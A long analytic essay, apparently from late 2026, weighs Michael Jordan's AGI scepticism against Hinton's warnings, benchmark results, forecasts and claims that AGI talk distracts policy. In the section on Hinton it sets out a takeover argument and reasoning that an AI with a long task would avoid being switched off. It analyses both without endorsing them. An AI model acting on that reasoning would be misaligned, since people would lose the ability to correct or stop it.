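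They reserve the word "agent" for something that acts in a changing world, revises its ideas as evidence comes in and forms new goals. They see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do this. But in March 2025 they judged that all existing systems were very far from it, and that making large models larger wouldn't turn them into agents. They also expected these models to be least accurate in situations that were entirely new or rare in their training data.

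### What a checker adds to human text

Training a model to continue text favours whatever people would have written, including their mistakes. If that were the only training, the model would probably struggle to get beyond what people already know.

Laboratories now add another training stage, where the model attempts problems that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. The training program then adjusts the model's numbers to make successful attempts more likely. Because the tests provide the correction, nobody needs to write the solution beforehand. Jordan accepted a similar point about AlphaGo, which learned from simulated games.

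An agent can also learn from tools after training. When it runs its own program and reads the error message, it learns something that wasn't in any book. Suppose it has a correct idea once in every 1,000 attempts. Without a checker, nobody could find that idea among the 999 wrong ones. With a reliable checker and 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of finding at least one correct idea is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3 per cent. Human text doesn't set an upper limit on what the agent can find, but it still matters a great deal, because a model that has learned all of number theory will make better guesses than one that hasn't.

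The calculation assumes that checking takes little time or effort and always gives the right answer. That is nearly true in formal mathematics and often true in software. Hospital staff who try a new admissions policy may wait a year for the results and then argue about what they mean. We would therefore expect agents to surpass their human sources much sooner in mathematics than in running hospitals, and so far that seems to have happened.

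### Forecasts without dates

Jordan's best-known forecast, from the 2018 essay, is that people will stay ahead of computers "for the foreseeable future" at abstract reasoning about "real-world situations". He added that people and computers would need to work together on the most pressing problems. The Institute (2021), a magazine for engineers, repeated the forecast in a profile of him.

In the same essay he described the field as very far from achieving its human-imitative aims. Programs, he said, couldn't yet reason about the meaning of language, infer causes, handle uncertainty well or pursue long-term goals. This list is more useful than the forecast because people can look for progress on each item.

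Mathematics is the clearest case of progress in reasoning. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them at the set's launch in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent. Epoch had meanwhile corrected the set after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Faulty problems may have hidden some correct answers in 2025, but hardly enough to explain such a large rise.

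ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of how models deal with novelty. It consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released the games in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game, according to the foundation's "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3". On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used memory features that OpenAI had designed. The lower score is the fair one to compare with other companies' models. It is still below what people achieve, but far higher than Farrell and his co-authors' account would suggest.

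The nearest measure for long-term goals is the *50 per cent time horizon* from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) put GPT-4, from 2023, at about three and a half minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. In May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warned that it can't reliably measure beyond 16 hours with its tasks, and a correction in March had already cut some recent values by up to 20 per cent. There is no known figure for GPT-6 Astra.

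A horizon of 16 hours is also less impressive than it sounds, because models fail half their attempts at tasks of that length. If a model were equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task, a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would imply a 90 per cent horizon of about 2.4 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of 14 minutes. Real failures are less regular, but an employer who needs work to be right 99 times in 100 can rely on these models only for tasks much shorter than 16 hours. Most of METR's tasks are also software tasks, which suit a program better than running a hospital ward would.

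### The Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that a function describing how the prime numbers are distributed equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. Some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. A month before the release, Terence Tao, perhaps the most admired living mathematician, had suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050.

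The proof started from human work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* traces it to Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he isn't yet an expert in those parts of the argument.

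He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Even so, the code might prove a slightly different statement, or the checking program might have a flaw that lets a bad step through. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library, dealt with both risks. They certified the statement as well as the proof, and ran several independent checkers on an exported copy that couldn't execute hidden code. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reported that a couple of checks were still running on 22 November, but that the completed ones had found no errors.

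The certificate covers the mathematics but not how much of the work Claude did. The account of Claude's role comes from an Anthropic employee in the week the company went public, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in it. Still, Alpöge was giving away credit for a problem he had dreamed of solving since college, which makes the account more believable. As of early December, he had not published a complete version that people could read. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, said that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hadn't decided whether to pay.

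Other AI-written mathematics has been checked less. In "Sharing AI progress in mathematics" (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, but the company warned that the rest could contain errors. The results with Lean proofs deserve much more weight, because a language model can write a wrong proof as fluently as a right one.

### Scoring Jordan

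| Forecast | Deadline | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "big-data winter" (2014) | Two to five years | Wrong: money kept flowing into data and machine learning |
| Good engineering of these systems will take decades (2014) | Decades | Open |
| Computers won't match people at abstract reasoning about real-world situations (2018) | "The foreseeable future" | Overtaken in much of mathematics, unsettled elsewhere |
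| The field is very far from imitating people (2018) | None | Overtaken for short conversations, otherwise too vague to score |
| AI won't break the secret of human intelligence "for now" (2025) | None | Apparently still true, but compatible with very capable machines |
| Companies will turn from OpenAI and Anthropic to models they run themselves (2026) | None | Too early to judge |

The entry on short conversations is based on a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego. Judges chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a program, and they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. The researchers had told the model to play a particular kind of person, and five minutes isn't long. Even so, few people in 2018 would have called a machine that could do this "very far" from imitating us.

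Jordan's forecast about abstract reasoning now depends heavily on the words "real-world". Prime numbers aren't a real-world situation in his sense, and neither is a small game on a screen. He can also point out that a gifted mathematician chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and directed the work, which is close to the human-machine partnership he recommended. But a reader of the 2018 essay would not have expected the machine to supply the hardest steps eight years later.

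Jordan's phrase "the foreseeable future" is too vague to check, but he has made a more specific forecast about the AI market. In late September 2026 he told Cerf he was "almost certain" that companies would come to see Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, as a workable alternative to paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Once they did, he said, the market would shift toward those models. An analyst could check that in two years by looking at what companies buy.

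### Hinton's argument about copies

Geoffrey Hinton set out his reasons for alarm in interviews and lectures from the spring of 2023, when he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He had spent decades hoping to improve neural networks by making them more like brains. He then came to suspect that digital networks already had a better way of learning, and he told the BBC that their intelligence was very different from ours. His argument runs roughly as follows:

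1. A network can learn a great deal by adjusting its connections, whether or not brains learn in the same way.
2. What it learns is a list of numbers, so any suitable computer can run an exact copy. A person's knowledge depends on her own brain and dies with her.
3. Thousands of copies can each study something different and pool the changes to their numbers, so that every copy benefits from what the others studied.
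4. Such a system can learn far more than any person and may become more intelligent than people.
5. A more intelligent system with goals of its own will probably seek control, since control helps with almost any goal, and people may be unable to stop it.

Jordan gave Cerf a different version, in which Hinton believes that we have figured out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon. Engineers could then make as many copies as they liked and combine what the copies learned, which would produce "a kind of exponential growth" and so superintelligence. Jordan found none of these steps credible, but he didn't say what was wrong with each. He remarked that Hinton had never created a company offering real services, but that has no bearing on whether copies of a program can pool what they learn.

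Jordan has the most support on the step about the brain, but his version is also least fair there. He told Gomes in 2014 that it was "patently false" that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, exploits an understanding of how the brain works. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls the early model of the neuron that inspired neural networks "complete rubbish". But Hinton's argument doesn't depend on anyone understanding the brain. Jordan himself says that nobody had to build an artificial chemist before building a chemical plant, and by the same reasoning nobody has to copy a brain before building something very capable.

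Nobody disputes that engineers can copy a model. AI companies run thousands of identical copies every day.

Pooling is also real, and it is a standard way to train large models. Suppose that K copies start with the same list of numbers, w. Copy number k studies its own batch of examples and calculates g_k, the direction in which its errors would increase fastest. The computers average these directions and move every copy a small step the other way:

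w_new = w − η × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_K)/K

Here η sets the step size. If the batches are the same size, the average is exactly what one copy would have calculated from all the examples together. A teacher can't pass knowledge to a pupil this way. Hinton compared the copies to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

That comparison somewhat overstates what current systems can do. Companies pool changes mainly during training, and a chatbot's parameters generally stay fixed while people use it. If one copy works out why a hospital's printer has jammed, the others don't automatically learn it, although it could save a note for them to read. Pooling also has diminishing returns. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so a hundred times as many copies reduce it only tenfold. When each step depends on the result of the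 previous one, extra copies can't start the later steps early.

It is less clear that pooled learning leads to greater intelligence. Language models have had broader factual knowledge than any person for several years, and for much of that time they still made childish mistakes, so breadth alone evidently wasn't enough. The results in mathematics and software since then support Hinton's view more than Jordan allows, but they don't show that a system would be equally good at persuading a parliament or running a company. Although ten thousand copies might multiply the speed of learning, Jordan is right that a single multiplication isn't exponential growth. Exponential growth would require the system to keep making its successors better at improving the next ones.

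On control, Jordan mocked the idea that OpenAI's agents were self-aware and looking for a way to destroy people. Hinton's argument doesn't require self-awareness or hatred. A program with a long task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then finish the task. Whether real systems will act on such reasons depends on how companies train and restrict them, so this step in the argument is plausible but not established.

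Jordan was kinder about Yoshua Bengio, another eminent researcher who warns that AI could threaten humanity's existence, because Bengio "takes action" on safety. That is a reasonable thing to admire, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge of science fiction. If the danger is fictional, Bengio's practical work on it would be as misplaced as Hinton's speeches.

### Whether AI speeds up AI research

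The exponential growth that Jordan doubts depends on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better ones, which then help even more. Common Dreams quotes Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, warning in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. Wang isn't neutral, since he is an executive who sells such models, but he was also asking his industry to change course.

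"When AI builds itself" (Anthropic, June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. But research also involves choosing what to try, waiting for experiments to run and deciding whether to believe the results. If programming took half of a researcher's time and AI made it ten times faster, a project would take 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time. She would finish about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant programming would only double her speed.

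In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, on which Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in "Research acceleration" (September 2026). It does well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

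An independent test gives some idea of what is missing. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?", Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, but the outcome fits what one would expect from systems that learn mostly from tasks a program can check, because no program can yet check whether research is good.

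Even a large speed-up wouldn't guarantee runaway progress, because the problems may get harder as researchers solve the easier ones. Suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation lets researchers do the same amount of work on the next one in four-fifths of the time. If each new generation also takes a quarter more work than the last, the two effects cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and every generation takes 12 months. If it takes only a tenth more work, the second generation takes 10.6 months and the third 9.3, and in theory an endless series of generations would fit into 100 months. Shortages of chips and electricity would interrupt the series long before that, but perhaps not before the models had become very capable. If each generation takes two-fifths more work, the intervals lengthen from 12 months to 13.4 and then 15, so progress slows even though AI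 helps at every step.

All three cases are compatible with Claude writing 80 per cent of the code. Telling them apart would require measuring how quickly the remaining problems are getting harder, which the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI don't do. Jordan's label of science fiction and Wang's appeal to automated research therefore both leave open whether a runaway will happen.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has a more careful version of Jordan's scepticism. "AI as Normal Technology", his essay with Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, he said that this view holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He takes that possibility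 seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. That seems right about jobs, because a hospital or a law firm takes years to reorganize. It is less reassuring about a dangerous system, because the laboratory that builds one can start using it immediately.

### How far away the experts think it is

Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because people define the target differently. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for a more demanding version. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In 2023 Hinton expected machines to surpass people within five to twenty years, but "without much confidence".

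"Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much longer timelines. Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date for that agreement is 2050. AGI here means a system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thinks its median expert has been substantially underestimating recent progress.

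Multiplying those figures (0.8 × 0.5) gives a rough probability of 40 per cent that AGI will exist by 2050. Multiplying group medians isn't strictly valid, and AGI would still fall short of superintelligence. But a 40 per cent chance within 24 years, from one of the more cautious panels, is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole subject is fiction. These experts could all be wrong, and so could Jordan, who hasn't published a probability to compare with theirs.

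### Whether lawmakers can do anything with the idea

An idea's appearance in fiction is weak evidence about whether engineers will build it. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and a year later thought of the chain reaction that makes such bombs possible. But fiction also describes time machines, which nobody has built, so the example shows only that a government has to look at the engineering before it dismisses an idea.

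Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, written against a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence, makes the same charge of science fiction as Jordan. It suggests that the claim that AI will "destroy humanity" becomes much more plausible if "destroy" is replaced with "save", because AI might help with vaccines, asteroids and the climate. But a technology can be much more likely to help than to harm and still be too dangerous to leave unregulated. If a new vaccine had a 95 per cent chance of saving a million lives and a 5 per cent chance of starting an epidemic, no regulator would approve it just because the good outcome was more likely. *The Misguided Panic* itself calls for experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful AI systems.

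Jordan could make the better objection that nobody can yet write a precise rule about superintelligence. An inspector enforcing a ban would need to know when a system had exceeded the limit, but GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on the same games on the same day, depending on the software around it. A ban with a limit of 80 per cent would have applied to the model with one set of software but not the other. Lawmakers could avoid some of this problem by regulating things an inspector can observe, such as whether a company tested a model before using it to build the next one.

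## Whether talk of AGI distracts research and policy

Jordan's distraction claim describes what economists call *crowding out*, in which one problem loses attention, talent, money or legislation to another. Testing it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a parliamentary committee used to hold ten hearings a year on AI, all about hospitals, credit and hiring, and now holds twelve on those subjects and eight on superintelligence. The older subjects' share has fallen from 100 to 60 per cent, though they get more hearings than before. They have gained two hearings because of the new subject if the committee would otherwise have held ten on them, but lost three if it would have held fifteen.

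Newspaper readers, doctoral students, investors and legislators each have something different to contribute, so talk of AGI could distract one group without affecting the others.

| What might be lost | Evidence for distraction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | People who read about extinction worry less about faulty or biased systems | Their worry about those systems stays level or rises |
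| Young researchers | Students who would have worked on reliable systems give it up because of talk about AGI | Those students leave for better pay, or never wanted such work |
| Money | Funders cut applied research to pay for work on AGI | The money is new, or the same funders pay for both |
| Legislation | Lawmakers drop a bill on existing systems to make time for one on AGI | The bill fails for other reasons, or both pass |

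### Fear of AGI and the race to build it

In his 2025 paper, Jordan complains that people in public discussion are expected to side with "hype or hysteria", the view that AI will bring an era of plenty or the view that it will destroy the human species. He objects to both, but they could distract people in different ways, and he often moves from one to the other without saying so.

Jordan's remarks in Paris that February were about the hype around AGI. He said the race to build the biggest language model "is going to ruin us" and, HEC Paris reports, that the dream of superintelligence would first make a lot of money for the companies marketing it. He complains about the fear of AGI when he talks about Geoffrey Hinton or Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

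Many people who fear AGI also want to stop the race to build it, which would free researchers and computers for the other work Jordan wants done. In November, Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, Jordan's old university, called for developers to stop training new frontier models immediately. According to Common Dreams, he wanted society to have time to adapt to "the revolutionary tech we already have". That phrase is consistent with Jordan's views, but he probably would not have joined the call.

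But fear of AGI also helped to start the race to build it. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AGI could kill everyone, had got many people interested in building it, helped DeepMind to get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish report on Coxon's resignation, quotes him as saying that people at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to build the technology themselves despite the risk.

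Altman's account is better evidence for Jordan's case than anything Jordan cites. If it is right, talk of a dangerous superintelligence drew founders and money into efforts to build one. But that doesn't mean those founders would otherwise have been improving hospital software.

### "Theater" before a stock-market listing

When Cerf asked Jordan about the calls to slow AI down, Jordan answered, "It's theater." He thinks the AI companies know they will keep going and want to protect themselves by saying they are protecting humanity, while controlling how governments regulate them. He connected this with their plans to list on the stock market, since a listed company has to explain its results to shareholders every three months and could excuse a missed target by saying it was working to save humanity.

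Jordan offered no document or witness for this, and the dates fit it only partly. In May 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That was more than three years before Jordan's interview with Cerf, who still spoke of Anthropic's and OpenAI's listings as upcoming. The listings can't explain why the warnings began, though they might have affected what executives said in 2026.

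Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a different reason. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares governments to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello, and worries that AI is advancing far faster than they can act. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an earlier essay in which he called the money to be made from AI "the trap", because trillions of dollars a year make restraint hard. Amodei admits that the industry has the motive Jordan accuses it of, and presents it as a reason for outside rules. An executive who wanted rules that suited his own company might write the same thing. Amodei's argument would be more convincing if he backed a rule that burdened Anthropic more than its rivals.

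Jordan's charges against the young people who resign are easier to check. He told Cerf that many of them aren't really engineers and come from philosophy or the humanities, and that they claim to be giving up money when they already have their stock options. Coxon is a mathematician who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares there. He still owns shares in OpenAI.

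Jordan was wrong about Coxon's work and about his Anthropic shares, but right if he meant that Coxon wasn't leaving the industry empty-handed. The OpenAI shares are a poor explanation for the resignation, because Coxon accused OpenAI as well. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A senior employee trying to reassure investors would be unlikely to say that.

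Jordan could answer that a product dangerous enough to end the world sounds valuable, so alarm is good advertising. But if cautious statements protect the companies and frightening ones advertise them, no statement by anyone in the industry could count against his theory. Jordan also has interests of his own, including a seat on the board of United Masters. Such interests are a reason to check a person's claims more carefully, but they are little evidence of whether talk of AGI crowds out other research and policy work, because a warning's sincerity doesn't determine whether it distracts people.

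### What five headlines did to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim directly for public attention. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report three online experiments from the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

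One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about harms AI causes now, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter if they happened.

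The frightening headlines did frighten people somewhat. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The test of distraction is what they did to ratings of the immediate risks, compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate risks | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
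| Capability, 1 to 10 | not used | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The figures in brackets are P-values. A P-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines did nothing, and Hoes and Gilardi raised theirs to allow for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 69 tests of effects that don't exist would produce three or four false discoveries on average. Jordan had described the same danger to Gomes in 2014, using his example of a table with too many columns.

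One figure in the table does look like distraction. In the second study, people who read about extinction thought the immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The finding did not hold up in the third study, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check such results.

The third study's non-significant result doesn't prove that reading those headlines had no effect. The published effect and its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 imply a 95 per cent interval for impact of about −0.2 to +0.4. The other two ten-point ratings have lower limits of about −0.2 and −0.1. Reading the headlines might therefore have reduced concern about present harms by a fifth of a point out of ten, but probably not by much more.

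People's initial priorities were also roughly what Jordan would want. They rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely. They expected both kinds of harm to matter about equally if they happened.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence about how newspapers and parliaments respond. A participant can rate every risk nine out of ten, while editors and committees have limited space and time and must choose which risks to cover. The participants also answered right after reading five headlines, whereas a legislator in 2026 has heard about superintelligence from lobbyists, constituents and colleagues for months.

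The University of Zurich quotes Hoes as saying, fairly carefully, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, but the article's title is less qualified. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts the result for individuals but treats the effects on funding, regulators and the political agenda as open questions. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure well-documented harms.

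Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction isn't even a very good way to get the public's attention. They say it hasn't produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily imagine themselves in that situation. They report that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organisations that run or advise campaigns, so they know the problem at first hand but also have an approach to promote. If they are right, talk of extinction may have hurt the campaigners who relied on it more than anyone else.

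### Students who might have done something else

Jordan seems to care most about the effect on young people. In the May 2026 podcast, transcribed by Web Directions, he said that many 20- and 25-year-olds want to build things that help their families and countries. But he said well-known scientists tell them that the work is too dangerous, or that superintelligence will arrive soon and leave them nothing to do. He called this "so demoralizing". He added that students who watch famous people on podcasts see only two choices, to be exuberant or alarmist.

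Jordan has taught for decades and presumably hears this from students, but he didn't say how many changed their plans. The popularity of his first-year course at Berkeley doesn't settle the question, because a student can take it and later decide that there is no point in a career. A survey asking doctoral students what work they had considered and why they gave it up would be much better evidence.

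Some students have certainly changed direction. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price discusses a 2023 Washington Post article on how elite universities such as Stanford had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". But these students crowd out the engineering Jordan wants only if they would otherwise have done it. If he is right that many of the people who worry about superintelligence come from philosophy and the humanities and were never engineers, then that worry hasn't drawn them away from engineering, which weakens his argument.

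The race to build AGI more plausibly competes for engineers, because it recruits people with the skills needed to build Jordan's infrastructure. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that about 70 per cent of new American PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. That rise came before ChatGPT, and most of it came before the public had heard much about AGI. Companies offered high pay and computers that universities couldn't afford, and their offers would have been hard to refuse whatever the companies called their goal. Many of those graduates went to work on advertising, shopping or search, where they may have built the kind of system Jordan studies.

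Research on safety takes a much smaller share of the field. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that safety accounted for about 2 per cent of research articles on AI. It defined safety broadly, to include making systems robust and understandable as well as keeping advanced ones under control. Some of the engineering Jordan calls for would therefore count as safety research, and work on superintelligence would make up only part of the 2 per cent.

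### Where the money goes

Building large models is very expensive. According to HEC Paris, OpenAI and its partners announced a plan in January 2025, called Stargate, to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on existential risk from AI, offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety, which is less than Stargate would spend in three hours at its planned rate.

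One call for proposals is only part of what funders and companies spend on safety, and the data centres will also run ordinary services, perhaps including hospital software. Even so, the gap in spending is large. If talk about AGI is diverting large sums from reliable engineering, it must be doing so by encouraging the race, because the safety grants are too small to account for it.

It is harder to say whether the race to build AGI takes money from applied work. An investor who buys shares in OpenAI hopes for a large profit, and without AGI he would probably have bought shares in another company, not paid a hospital to check its sepsis alerts. Electricity, chips and engineers' time are different, because a laboratory that buys them raises the price for everyone else. A hospital loses something to the race when it can't afford a good statistician because an AI company has doubled the going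 salary.

Public funders have not obviously abandoned applied research. In May 2023, the month of the statement on extinction, the American government announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes. One of them, led by Carnegie Mellon University, studies how AI can help people make decisions in public health and disasters, a subject very close to Jordan's interests.

Sometimes the same money serves both purposes. Also in 2023, Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about extinction, joined the National Science Foundation in a $20 million programme for what they called safe learning-enabled systems. They asked researchers for ways to establish with high confidence that a system that learns from data will behave safely, even in conditions its designers didn't expect. Jordan has been asking for something like this since 2014.

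These figures come from different years and count different things, so they can't show how much a funder would have given to applied work if no one had been talking about AGI. A funder's own records might show this. If its minutes showed that it had cancelled a programme on medical error to pay for one on superintelligence, Jordan would have a clear case.

### Which laws passed and which waited

The timetable of the European Union's AI Act seems to support Jordan. Since August 2025 the Act has placed duties on companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. The Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, which help decide who gets a job or a loan and are close to what Jordan calls inference-and-decision systems. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026.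 The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The European Commission gave different reasons when it proposed the delay in November 2025. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and many member states hadn't yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission also wanted to reduce costs for business, which companies had lobbied hard for. These reasons don't have much to do with superintelligence, and the late standards cover matters such as accuracy, robustness and data quality. The delay is therefore better evidence for Jordan's claim that the engineering is immature than for his claim about distraction.

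The order in which the rules were written also makes the European case less clear. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, was mainly about high-risk uses and had no separate chapter on general-purpose models. Lawmakers added one after ChatGPT appeared and argued about it at length in late 2023. Those arguments may have taken time that the high-risk rules needed. But many of the duties they added concern documentation and copyright, which have nothing to do with extinction. The law that postponed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

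California's record could support either side, depending on the year:

| | Future or catastrophic risks | Existing uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the largest models | He signed several bills on deepfakes |
| 2025 | He signed a law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | He vetoed a bill to stop employers relying only on software to fire people |

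The record from 2025 alone could suggest that catastrophic risk had pushed workers' rights aside, but the record from 2024 would suggest the opposite. In his 2025 veto message, Newsom said he shared the concern about misuse at work but thought the bill's notice requirements were too broad. He may have had other reasons, such as pressure from employers, but they would have applied just as much if nobody had mentioned AGI.

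Other places passed or began enforcing laws on existing systems while the argument about extinction was most prominent. In August 2024, Illinois passed a law, in force since January 2026, that forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it. New York City began enforcing a law on hiring software in July 2023, about five weeks after the statement on extinction. Employers who use such software must commission an independent audit for bias and publish the results, but researchers who checked 391 employers found published audits from only 18. The law largely leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them, and lawmakers could have made that mistake without being distracted by talk of extinction.

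Talk of superintelligence has produced much ceremony in Washington. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development"). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. According to Axios' "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions", the United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American side calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's own statement calls them an AI dialogue.

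Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more forceful proposal in Congress in September. Their bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist. It has not become law. If these efforts have crowded out a federal law on hospital software or credit scores, it should be possible to identify that law. A committee chair's statement that she had dropped one to make time for superintelligence would be far better evidence than any comparison of dates.

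The nearest thing to such a statement comes from Britain. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so that it could concentrate on the most serious risks. The risks it chose included cyber-attacks, chemical weapons, fraud and child abuse, most of which don't require superintelligence. Jordan could fairly cite this as a case where talk of grave dangers narrowed a public institution's work, but it isn't a clear example of science fiction displacing engineering.

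A year earlier, a House of Lords committee had concluded that fears about human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from immediate problems, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes. The committee thought catastrophic risks were less likely but couldn't rule them out, so it had evidently considered them without neglecting other issues.

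### The distraction argument in formal terms

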